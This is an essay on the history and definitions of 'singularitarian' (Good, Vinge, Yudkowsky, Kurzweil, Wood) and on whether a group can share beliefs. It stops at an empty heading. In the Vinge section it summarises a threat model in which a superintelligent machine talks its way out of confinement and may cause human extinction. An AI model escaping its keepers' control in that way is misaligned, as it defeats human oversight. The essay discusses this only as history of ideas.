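# Do Self-Identified Singularitarians Share Beliefs About AI and the Intelligence Explosion?

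## The singularity idea and the people who took its name

A technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology. Most versions centre on a mind far more intelligent than any human, but writers have defined the break in several incompatible ways. In the 1990s, people in the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to go beyond present human limits, began to call those who took the prediction seriously "Singularitarians". Some of those people adopted the name for themselves.

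Outsiders easily take the name "Singularitarian" to imply three separate beliefs: that AI will soon start to improve itself, that the improvement will accelerate out of control in a very short time, and that people ought to help this happen. A person could hold any one of these without the others, and the two writers who did most to start the subject already disagreed about whether people ought to help.

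### Good's argument

The earlier of the two was I. J. Good, a British mathematician who, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, then held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made an argument that takes only a few steps:

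1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
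5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such a machine, but his argument doesn't establish how fast it would happen. The argument is consistent with a round of design taking ten years or an afternoon.

People who quote Good often leave out the condition in the fifth step. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ends the quotation just before it. The shortened quotation makes Good seem less cautious than the full paper does, though Good was hopeful even there. The paper's summary opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth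 century. Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess about its successors, which other machines would design.

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates Good's 1965 paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a text Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and might take control. The 1965 paper stated the idea in a compact form that later writers could quote.

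### Vinge's singularity

The word came from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, he argued that the future becomes unpredictable once people create intelligences greater than their own. History then reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, he wrote, and the world passes beyond human understanding.

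The singularity mattered to Vinge as a novelist because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now had to include an intervening nuclear war, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. His own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids this problem differently. According to the SF Encyclopedia, it uses suspended animation to carry the story past the period in which, by implication, humanity's singularity took place. The novel therefore doesn't depict the event, which Vinge thought indescribable.

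A fuller statement came in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. The essay lists four ways in which this might happen:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
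- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. The essay's practical suggestions are modest, such as allowing human-computer teams to enter chess tournaments. Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all the projects on the list and might bring about the singularity first. Someone who learned the idea from this essay could therefore have expected a singularity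 while regarding AI as the slow way to get there.

Vinge based his timing mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which mattered to the first three routes. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

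The essay then makes an argument close to Good's. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, which includes making still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale. Vinge credited Good with the essence of this runaway process. The word "singularity" had an older use. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own essay insists that superhuman intelligence is the essential feature of the singularity.

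Vinge was ambivalent about the singularity. Vinge warned that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are tools of rabbits. Confining it would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers could eventually talk its way out. Banning it would also fail, because automation offers such large economic and military advantages that someone else would build it first. Human extinction was one possible result and, in Vinge's view, perhaps not the most frightening. Vinge also allowed that none of this might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before producing such a machine.

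Good wanted the machine built early, for the sake of human survival. Vinge expected much the same machine but admitted that he sometimes wished it were a thousand years away.

### The people, their lists and their institute

These ideas found an audience among transhumanists. The biologist Julian Huxley appears to have introduced the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, gave it its first modern definition, as Bostrom recounts. In 1988 More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, whose title is a made-up opposite of "entropy". Its readers called themselves Extropians. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, devoted to boundless growth and overcoming biological limits.

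More and Morrow also founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom and in 1990 according to *The Subculture*. Its email list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s, mattered more than its conferences. Regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney, and in 1998 members argued at length over Vinge's singularity. Bostrom, who knew the scene from inside, remembers that the list also drew people who enjoyed the discussion but "were not necessarily joiners", so a person's presence in the archive is weak evidence of what they believed.

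Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded a broader group, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought the singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that AI would never bring very sudden change. Because transhumanists disagreed on this, a separate name for those who took the singularity seriously had some use.

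The name "singularitarian" dates from 1991, and its users have redefined it more than once. In April 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old writer on AI, told the Extropians he was starting a mailing list for singularitarians. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the intended members as people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. The list was for practical projects, and he directed general philosophy, and debate over whether a given future is desirable in principle, to the Extropian list. He approved each subscriber but wrote that controlling who could join did not give him any authority to decide who was a singularitarian.

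The SL4 list, which began in February 2000, had a wider scope. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of future shock. In the email *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained that the levels were meant to measure which technologies a person can consider calmly; someone at level two can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Level four was for the most shocking prospects, including superintelligence. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, a participant remembers that SL4 was an offshoot of the Extropian list, that AI was SL4's biggest subject, and that people there argued over whether AI would be safe by default.

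In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its stated mission, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for humanity. The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel soon became an important donor. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality, and the Institute found many of its recruits there. The Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

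Most of the public learned about the singularity from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had written about accelerating technology in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the word familiar far beyond the mailing lists. He used it to mean a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued from long-run exponential trends, above all in computing power, and put the singularity at around 2045.

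In a short statement of what the Singularity Institute was and was not about, its staff wrote that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, and that faster chips would not solve it.

Despite these differences, both camps spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Institute ran every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The 2008 press release, which Fox forwarded to the SL4 list, named Kurzweil and Intel's chief technology officer as headline speakers (Fox, 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*). Speaking at or attending a Summit did not mean that someone identified as a Singularitarian.

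| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion |
| 1983 | Vinge writes about the singularity in *Omni* |
| 1986 | Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* appears |
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1991 | The name "singularitarian" comes into use |
| 1993 | Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
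| 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian mailing list |
| 2000 | SL4 begins in February; the Singularity Institute follows in July |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2006 | The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford on 13 May |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2012 | The Institute holds its last Summit in October and sells the event to Singularity University in December |

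### What the name might tell

People who call themselves singularitarians may have different events in mind. The label also leaves open whether they expect an intelligence explosion, whether they expect AI to set it off, when they expect it, and whether they think people should hurry it, steer it or try to hold it back. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil would not have given the same answers, and Good wrote 26 years before the word "singularitarian" existed.

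The name "singularitarian" could help us infer a person's beliefs about AI in two ways. Some beliefs follow from a name because nobody can reject them and still use the name correctly. For example, a self-described vegetarian who eats beef every week is misusing the word. Other beliefs are merely likely. A vegetarian probably worries about how farmers treat animals, but some avoid meat only for their heart health, and they are still using the word correctly. If a person calls themselves a singularitarian, which other beliefs about AI follow from the name, and which are merely likely?

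## What "singularitarian" has meant since 1991

The answer depends on which definition of "singularitarian" a person uses, and people have offered at least five since 1991. Some definitions describe people who expect a singularity, while others describe people who try to bring one about. These groups differ because someone can expect a singularity without being willing to help cause it.

### Mark Plus's word

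Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Extropians liked new words and new names. The Observer reported that Max More was born Max O'Connor, and mentioned Plus as another notable Extropian with an upbeat surname. More's (2001) word list also credits Plus with "evoluture", a half-serious 1991 word for an organism that evolved, unlike a creature, which somebody created.

According to *Lexicon of Terms*, a later copy of the Extropians' word list, Plus used "singularitarian" to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Another early definition, which Yudkowsky quoted without naming its writer, was a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Only the second definition requires a person to argue for the idea, and neither requires them to want a singularity, just as someone can argue that a war is coming without being in favour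 of it.

So a singularitarian in Plus's sense had to believe in the concept of a singularity but didn't have to want one. To "believe the concept" could mean thinking that a singularity will happen, or only that it could. Singularitarians also didn't have to expect AI to cause it, because the Extropians' entry for "singularity" lists AI as one driver alongside nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and neuroscience.

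The word seems to have had little use for several years. More last updated the Extropian list properly in 1994. When he returned to it in December 2001, he named "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he still had to add.

### Yudkowsky takes over the word

By then the word had come to mean someone who wanted to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list was for such people, rather than for anyone who merely found the singularity plausible. When asked whether he would accept "lurkers", who read a list without posting, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Singularitarians policy* that there were no lurkers or posters, "only Singularitarians", and that members didn't have to post. The list's charter described pooling members' time, brains, influence and money.

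In a later comment on the LessWrong post *guardians of the gene pool*, Yudkowsky recalled that Plus had coined "singularitarian" but "didn't do much with it". He said he had asked Plus for ownership of the word and Plus had agreed. He now defined it "to involve activism", and said anyone who meant something else could call themselves a "Singularian". One reader asked if he was joking and couldn't see how anyone could own a word.

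The reader was right about ownership, since Plus could give his blessing but couldn't stop other people from using the word as they liked. But Yudkowsky argued that it would be absurd to call someone an environmentalist if they valued the environment, but much less than the strip mines that could replace it, and he wanted "singularitarian" to work the same way. The ending "-arian" doesn't settle the matter, because it can refer to what someone does, as in "vegetarian", or to what they expect, as in "millenarian".

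Yudkowsky (2000) fully redefined the word in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which is dated 1 January 2000 and which he revised until April 2001. He defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". He openly changed both halves of the word. The ending now meant an active advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" now meant the event instead of the idea.

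Under the new definition, a singularitarian was someone who acts to increase the chance of a singularity. Thinking a singularity probable was no longer enough, and it was no longer required, because a person who puts the chance at one in ten can act to increase it as sincerely as a person who is certain.

Yudkowsky then loosened the definition with a list of permitted variations. A singularitarian could want only a particular kind of singularity, want it as a means to something greater, or help bring it about from curiosity. They could think it better than the alternatives without finding it "something to sing hosannas about". They could also take "singularity" to mean a drastic change from accelerating technology, without greater-than-human intelligence. That last variation contradicts the definition, which is about creating such an intelligence, but Yudkowsky didn't remark on the conflict.

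The rest of the document consists of nine principles, four of which he called definitional and five descriptive. In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to a singularitarian AI, but this forced him to hedge most of them until they were no longer interesting. The four that survived became the definitional principles. He thought the others depended more on a person's opinions about how the universe works, so someone could disprove one of them without weakening the case for wanting a singularity.

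### The four principles that define a singularitarian

Yudkowsky's first principle, Singularity, leaves open what the singularity is. He listed points on which members differ: whether people could understand the result, whether a feedback process drives it, how far the new minds would surpass human ones, and whether their improvement would ever stop. He thought these differences should matter little in practice. A member who expects rapid economic growth to end poverty and hunger should, he wrote, divide their efforts in about the same way as one who expects machines to convert the whole planet into tiny computers, with every human living on as software in a private paradise.

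He gave no calculation for this, and it is doubtful. Someone who expects economic growth to bring about the singularity has no obvious reason to fund AI research before, say, cheaper energy. He conceded that in practice people's pictures of the singularity do affect them, because a person who spends years imagining a far more rational mind starts to model their own thinking on it. The principle therefore requires a member to have some picture of the singularity, but almost any picture will do.

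Activism is central to the redefinition, and Yudkowsky treated it as a matter of degree. He put a person who helps when the occasion arises at 25% of the principle, one who looks for occasions at 50%, and one who plans and creates them at 80%. He admitted that many singularitarians might, for the moment, only be waiting for something to do, but they still counted if they had the will. The principle is therefore hard to check from outside, because a committed singularitarian with no project looks the same as someone who is merely interested.

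Under the principle of ultratechnology, the singularity is a natural event triggered by technology. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that anything done by pressing a button is technology and anything done by chanting a spell is magic. Artificial intelligence counts as technology, as do direct changes to the brain and links between brains and computers, so a singularitarian did not have to favour AI. A new personal philosophy does not count, however much wiser it makes people. Religious members were welcome if they kept their religion separate from the singularity. They could say that the singularity would trigger Armageddon, but anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky described this principle as a constraint on terminology more than on belief, but he still wanted members to regard violators as posers, because he expected the movement to attract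 cranks once it went public.

Globalism excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky's example is a woman who wants to be the first person to move her mind into a computer, expects that person to take everything, and is content to leave everyone else behind. He doesn't count her as a singularitarian, even though she is trying to cause a singularity. He compares singularitarians to libertarians, who want liberty for a whole society, whatever their reasons, while someone who wants liberty only for himself might do just as well under a dictator.

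The principle requires a willingness to share the fate of other people, but doesn't specify what that fate is. A member could expect godhood if they thought it was open to everyone, or expect the singularity to exterminate humanity if they thought it would kill them too. They could also expect the first group with an AI to control the universe, if they were willing to let another singularitarian get there first.

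The definitional principles require only one belief about the future, that technology could bring about a singularity by natural means. The other requirements concern what a person wants and is prepared to do.

### The five principles that describe one

Most of the beliefs that outsiders associate with singularitarians appear among the descriptive principles.

Apotheosis is the hope that the singularity will give every human being endless life and growth. Yudkowsky asked members to accept only that this was possible. He wrote that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical". By 2001 he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would resemble kindness or love.

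Solidarity is the view that all of humanity could share the goal. Yudkowsky held it chiefly because he thought that reaching the singularity quickly gave people their best chance of survival. He wrote that people might still share the goal even if they knew that any superintelligence would kill everyone, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

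In support of the principle of Intelligence, Yudkowsky claimed that people today rely on arguments no Neanderthal could have followed, and that anyone who lacked those arguments got important things wrong. He saw no reason to think this process had ended, and he believed at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered as he had already found. He expected only greater minds to find them, and called this his ultimate reason for being a singularitarian. He also hoped that respect for intelligence would protect the movement from fanaticism, because members would put the thought "That's stupid" ahead of any ideology, including their own.

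Independence means that each singularitarian holds the goal personally and would carry on even if all the others died in a "tragic trucking accident". When one pays for another's project, neither owes the other gratitude or obedience, because both are pursuing their own ends. Yudkowsky wrote that no one, including himself, Vinge and the Singularity Institute, had authority over singularitarians unless they granted it. He warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did.

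Nonsuppression meant that members would not use coercion to stop the development of technologies they feared. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short planet-wide war, but he still opposed banning it. Members could fight back against a project that deliberately acted against their own.

Yudkowsky wrote that people could challenge or entirely renounce most of the nine principles and that "nobody will lose their 'status' as a Singularitarian". Five of the nine are descriptive, so "most" may mean that those five were optional and the other four were not. He wrote that someone was "almost certainly" not a singularitarian only if none of the nine held true of that person. He also said he had no particular authority to define the principles, which is in tension with his strictness about posers and his later remark about owning the word.

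The descriptive principles are poor evidence of what singularitarians thought. Yudkowsky said that they expressed majority opinions, but he reported no count of members' views. He also said he meant the document to add cohesion to the community, to make it easier to say "Singularitarians believe", and to some extent to shape singularitarians by shaping the idea. He was therefore partly trying to create the consensus he described. Yudkowsky did not stand by the principles for long. In October 2000, while recommending them to an Extropian, he said they needed revision, and he later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete.

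### Worley's "Yes and no"

Gordon Worley, another member of the circle, edited *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* for people who already knew transhumanist ideas. He kept the activist definition that a singularitarian advocates the singularity and works to produce it. He concluded that a person can therefore think the singularity will occur without being a singularitarian.

Worley answered "Yes and no" when asked whether singularitarians share a philosophy or a political view. He called the Principles "just" Yudkowsky's ideas about how singularitarians should be. He offered less support for the "yes". He said singularitarians had traits in common with other transhumanists but were more willing to leave other advances until after the singularity, when better minds could make them faster. He also said their personal philosophies were complex and "fairly consistent", though people can each have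 a consistent philosophy without sharing the same one.

Elsewhere in the FAQ, Worley generalised much more broadly about singularitarians. He explained the singularity as a feedback loop that an AI would start, and gave a range of dates that he said covered all singularitarians' predictions. He also wrote that they expected something about as close to utopia as possible, and wanted it as soon and as safely as they could get it. None of this follows from his definition. A newcomer who read the whole FAQ could reasonably have concluded that singularitarians had a doctrine, whatever the answer to that one question said. The FAQ was also a recruiting document. Worley, its editor, hoped that some reader would go on to help program the first self-improving AI, and he offered no survey or count to support his claims about members.

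Worley and Yudkowsky held nearly the same view on whether the singularity was inevitable, but they summed it up in opposite words. Worley wrote that singularitarians regard it as inevitable, though he allowed that a great enough disaster could prevent it. When someone asked Yudkowsky in April 1999 whether it was inevitable or contingent, he replied "Absolutely contingent", but added that it would occur eventually unless some disaster killed every human being. A survey that asked singularitarians "Is the singularity inevitable?" might therefore have recorded a disagreement where there was hardly any.

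### Kurzweil's definition and the loose one

Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public in 2005 and gave it a third meaning. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), he defined a singularitarian as anyone who "understands the Singularity" and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. A person can meet this definition without taking any action or approving of the singularity. Kurzweil himself described the singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with all of its consequences.

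Kurzweil's definition requires that a singularitarian "understands" the singularity, which presupposes that it is coming. He went on to say that many observers don't readily accept the "obvious implications" of his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, and technology with it, inherently speeds up. He said it had taken him forty years to see what was right in front of him. A sceptic who followed every step of his argument but rejected the conclusion would presumably not count as understanding the singularity. So Kurzweil's singularitarians, like Plus's, share a belief about the future. They have also thought about what it means for their own lives.

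Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* notes that Kurzweil calls himself a singularitarian, which it defines as someone who seriously considers the singularity's future importance for his own life. This definition is weaker still, because a person can seriously consider something without being convinced of it.

A still looser use of the term requires no reflection. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism* notes that some people call anyone who predicts a technological singularity a singularitarian. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* uses the term similarly when explaining the acronym, which two critics coined for a bundle of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. It describes singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. By that standard, a worried official and an enthusiastic programmer who make the same forecast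 are both singularitarians.

The wiki entry has also changed. Its earlier versions, which survive on the Alignment Forum, described an "ideology" whose advocates see a singularity as a desirable and achievable goal for the near future and expect it to end death, disease and scarcity. They also said that there was no definitive text believers had to accept. Later editors replaced the list of expectations with a history of the word's different uses. By 2013 the entry opened with a much vaguer phrase, "attitudes or beliefs favoring a technological singularity".

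### Wood's stance

A more recent definition asks for more beliefs than any of the others. The futurist David Wood describes himself as a singularitarian on his business card, and Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* sets out what he means by it. The stance concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Wood takes to be an AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. It consists of six answers:

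- AGI is possible.
- It could emerge within just a few decades.
- It would fundamentally change human existence.
- Once it starts to emerge, people will find it very hard to control.
- Some of the possible outcomes are deeply harmful to people.
- Other possible outcomes are profoundly good.

Several of these answers are weaker claims than they first appear. Wood says that AGI "could" come within a few decades, and in his summary he declines to rule out any date as too early or too late. He asks people to believe that both very bad and very good outcomes are possible, but he doesn't ask them to say which is more likely. None of the six answers is about AI improving itself, so a person could accept all of them and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will occur.

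Still, the stance excludes people whom the earlier definitions let in. Wood rejects the idea that a superintelligent machine would automatically be ethical, because clever humans aren't reliably good, a machine's idea of ethics might not match ours, the machine people actually build might be defective, and its makers might have programmed it so that it can't refuse a harmful order. Anyone confident that superintelligence will turn out kind therefore doesn't hold the stance, and Yudkowsky says he was once confident of that.

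Wood has also written a set of "Singularity Principles", which are easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's but have a different purpose. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* presents them as recommendations for making good outcomes of disruptive technology more likely. They don't set conditions for being a singularitarian.

### Some hard cases

The definitions agree about an enthusiast who expects superintelligence soon, knows the risks, and works on it. They come apart over less typical people.

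A woman who is certain that a singularity is coming, dreads it, and does nothing to help it along is a singularitarian under Plus's definition. She is also one under Kurzweil's, provided that she has thought about what the singularity means for her own life, as someone who dreads it probably has. She isn't one under Yudkowsky's, because she neither wants the singularity nor works for it. Worley advises people who are really frightened of the singularity to work on safe versions of the technologies that lead to it, rather than try to block it. If she followed that advice, she might do the same work as a singularitarian, but she would meet Yudkowsky's definition only if she had also come to think the result desirable, or at least better than the alternatives.

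Another case is an activist who works for a singularity and expects it to consist only of very fast economic growth. Yudkowsky's one-sentence definition excludes him, because he isn't trying to create a greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky's comments on that definition include him, and the principle of Singularity mentions a member with almost exactly the activist's views. Wood's test excludes him because it requires a view about AGI. Under the remaining definitions, his status depends on whether fast growth counts as a "singularity". Kurzweil would probably require more, since he expects human thinking to merge with technology.

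People often assume that Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist, is a singularitarian because he speaks enthusiastically about the long-run growth of computing power. Cannon (2016) declined the name in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*. Some people associate it with the view that the singularity is wholly good, but he thinks the singularity is "neither inherently good nor inherently evil". Some associate it with fatalism, which he rejects on practical grounds, because believing that people can make a difference may be essential to making one. Some associate it with indifference to humanity's place in the future, which he considers immoral. He also finds the word cumbersome.

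Cannon's first two reasons for refusing the name don't count against Yudkowsky's definition, because Yudkowsky also wrote that the good outcome could never be a promise and thought that people's choices mattered. His third reason, an objection to indifference towards humanity, does apply to the passage about dying in the creation of something better. But that passage belongs to Solidarity, a descriptive principle, and a singularitarian may renounce it. Cannon also advocates "human transformation into superintelligence", which is one way to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, so he seems to satisfy the one-sentence definition.

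Cannon rejects the label because he has a different idea of the singularity. He takes it to be a time when technology changes too fast for people, with their present intelligence, to predict or control it. Living through such a time might mean that humanity had failed to stay in charge. He wants superintelligence but doesn't want that failure, so he can't call himself a friend of the singularity as he understands it. Yudkowsky also held that being a singularitarian is a personal decision, which suggests that Cannon's refusal should be final.

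Kurzweil himself is a borderline case under Yudkowsky's definition because it is unclear whether he counts as an activist. He uses the name, expects the event, and writes warmly about escaping the limits of biological bodies. He has reservations, but Yudkowsky allowed members to have them. Kurzweil has also worked with computers for decades and told many readers about the singularity, which may well have made one more likely. But he presents it as the result of a very long trend, and a person who studies a trend isn't necessarily trying to make it continue. On Yudkowsky's scale, he might score the 25% of someone who helps when the occasion arises, or a good deal more, depending on why he wrote the book.

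| Case | Plus | Yudkowsky | Kurzweil | Loose use | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a singularity, dreads it, doesn't help | Yes | No | Yes, after some reflection | Yes | Only if she thinks it could also go very well |
| Works for a singularity that is only fast economic growth | If growth counts as a singularity | No by the definition, yes by his comments on it | Doubtful | If growth counts as a singularity | No |
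| Lincoln Cannon | Unclear, as he makes no firm prediction | Fits the definition, refuses the name | Probably | No firm prediction | Probably |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Works to build superintelligence, sure that it will be kind | Yes | Yes | Yes, after some reflection | Yes | No |

The only belief that every definition requires is that some kind of singularity is possible. The definitions of Plus and Kurzweil leave out whether the singularity is desirable, and Yudkowsky's leaves out whether it is likely. Wood's stance is explicitly about AI, but the others allow a singularity that comes about in some other way. None of the five definitions requires belief in an intelligence explosion.

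### Taking the name and being given it

Cannon's case also shows why it matters who applies the word. A self-identified singularitarian calls themselves one, as Yudkowsky, Worley, Kurzweil and Wood all did. An ascribed singularitarian is someone other people call by that name, whether or not they accept it. Cannon is ascribed but not self-identified, so his views are good evidence of what a transhumanist who takes the singularity seriously can think, but not of what self-identified singularitarians think.

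The self-identified group may always have been small. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) says that few people are willing to call themselves singularitarians. The article gives this as a reason to prefer the word "transhumanism", so the claim may be biased, but Wood also believes that only a small minority share his stance. He hopes that more people will become comfortable saying that they are singularitarians.

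The group of people whom others call singularitarians is larger and easier to get wrong. Old versions of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry name Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among the movement's leading figures who had written about what it means to be a singularitarian. The editors' judgement doesn't establish that Bostrom used the name for himself. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky, who did use the name, went badly because Horgan had wrongly assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

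According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky eventually suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the original activist meaning could avoid such confusion by calling themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

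## What it takes for a group to share a doctrine

"Singularitarians believe in an intelligence explosion" could mean that all of them do, that most of them do, or that an organisation has said so on their behalf. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. Churches and political parties make the differences easier to see, because most people know a member of one who disagrees with some of its official positions.

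### Counting believers

In the strictest sense, a group shares a belief only if every member holds it. A congregation of 200 people doesn't share a belief in the resurrection if even one of them doubts it. Hardly any large group would meet that standard, so people who write "Catholics believe" or "socialists believe" usually mean that most members do. In this weaker sense, a party shares the belief that taxes should be higher if 60% of its members hold it.

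A belief can also be more common among members than among comparable outsiders. Suppose 30% of a green party's members think eating meat is wrong, compared with 10% of other voters. Most members don't hold this belief, but members are three times as likely as other voters to hold it. Conversely, nearly all members believe that smoking causes cancer, but so does nearly everyone else, so knowing that someone is a member doesn't help predict whether they believe it.

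The result depends on which outsiders we choose. If the green party's members are mostly young city-dwellers, a group that often objects to meat, the party's 30% may be no higher than the figure for young city-dwellers outside the party. For singularitarians, the natural comparison is with other transhumanists or with programmers who follow AI. A comparison with the general public would mostly show that singularitarians are interested in technology.

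Members can also agree without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late, but may think that nobody else has. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, because each student then knows that the others know, knows that the others know this too, and so on. Similarly, most people in a parish might privately think that priests should be free to marry while assuming that everyone else would be shocked, and a secret ballot would reveal a majority that nobody knew about.

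Members can make the opposite mistake and see agreement where there isn't any, as Worley and Yudkowsky may have done when they generalised about singularitarians without counting them.

### Beliefs that a group accepts together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that people who attribute a belief to a group usually don't mean that most of its members hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives several examples that support this view. In one, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react, so it would be odd to say that the department believes it.

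A group may not hold a belief even when it is common knowledge that every member holds it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's next example, a company sets up one committee on office dress and another on the phone system, and happens to appoint the same people to both. They all think spandex trousers are wrong for the office, and they all know that they all think so. The dress committee may well believe that spandex is inappropriate, but the phone committee has no view on the matter, even though it has the same members.

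A group can even have a belief that none of its members holds. If politicians all privately oppose a ban but vote for it because their constituents demand it, observers would probably still say that the politicians as a group believe in the ban.

Gilbert proposes that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it "as a body". Each member openly shows that they are willing to take part if the others are, sometimes just by staying silent. Once all of them have done so, no member can cancel the commitment alone. Members don't have to believe the claim privately, but they mustn't contradict it when they speak for the group, and the others may rebuke anyone who does. A party spokesman who thinks his party's tax policy is foolish can say so only if he first makes clear that he is speaking personally.

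The account fits a reading club better than a large organisation. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that IBM can believe its profits have fallen without every assembly-line worker agreeing to anything. Gilbert suggested in reply that a convention might make the board's beliefs count as the company's. Looser communities have no board, and Andersen (2017) asks whether scientific communities, as opposed to research teams, have collective beliefs.

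Another worry is that Gilbert's groups don't really believe anything. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces this worry to Gilbert's description of the commitment as one to do something together, which sounds more like keeping up a position than thinking it true. Shokri proposes instead that a group believes a claim if a large enough majority of its members believe it in light of considerations that belong to the group, and also believe that most of the others do.

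The Singularity Institute could have accepted a belief in Gilbert's sense, because it had a staff and an official mission, but Singularitarians in general probably couldn't. A joint commitment to Yudkowsky's principles, for example, would have let members rebuke anyone who renounced one, but Yudkowsky let members renounce most of them and still call themselves Singularitarians. Even where a joint commitment exists, it doesn't reliably show what any one person thinks.

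### Overlap without a common core

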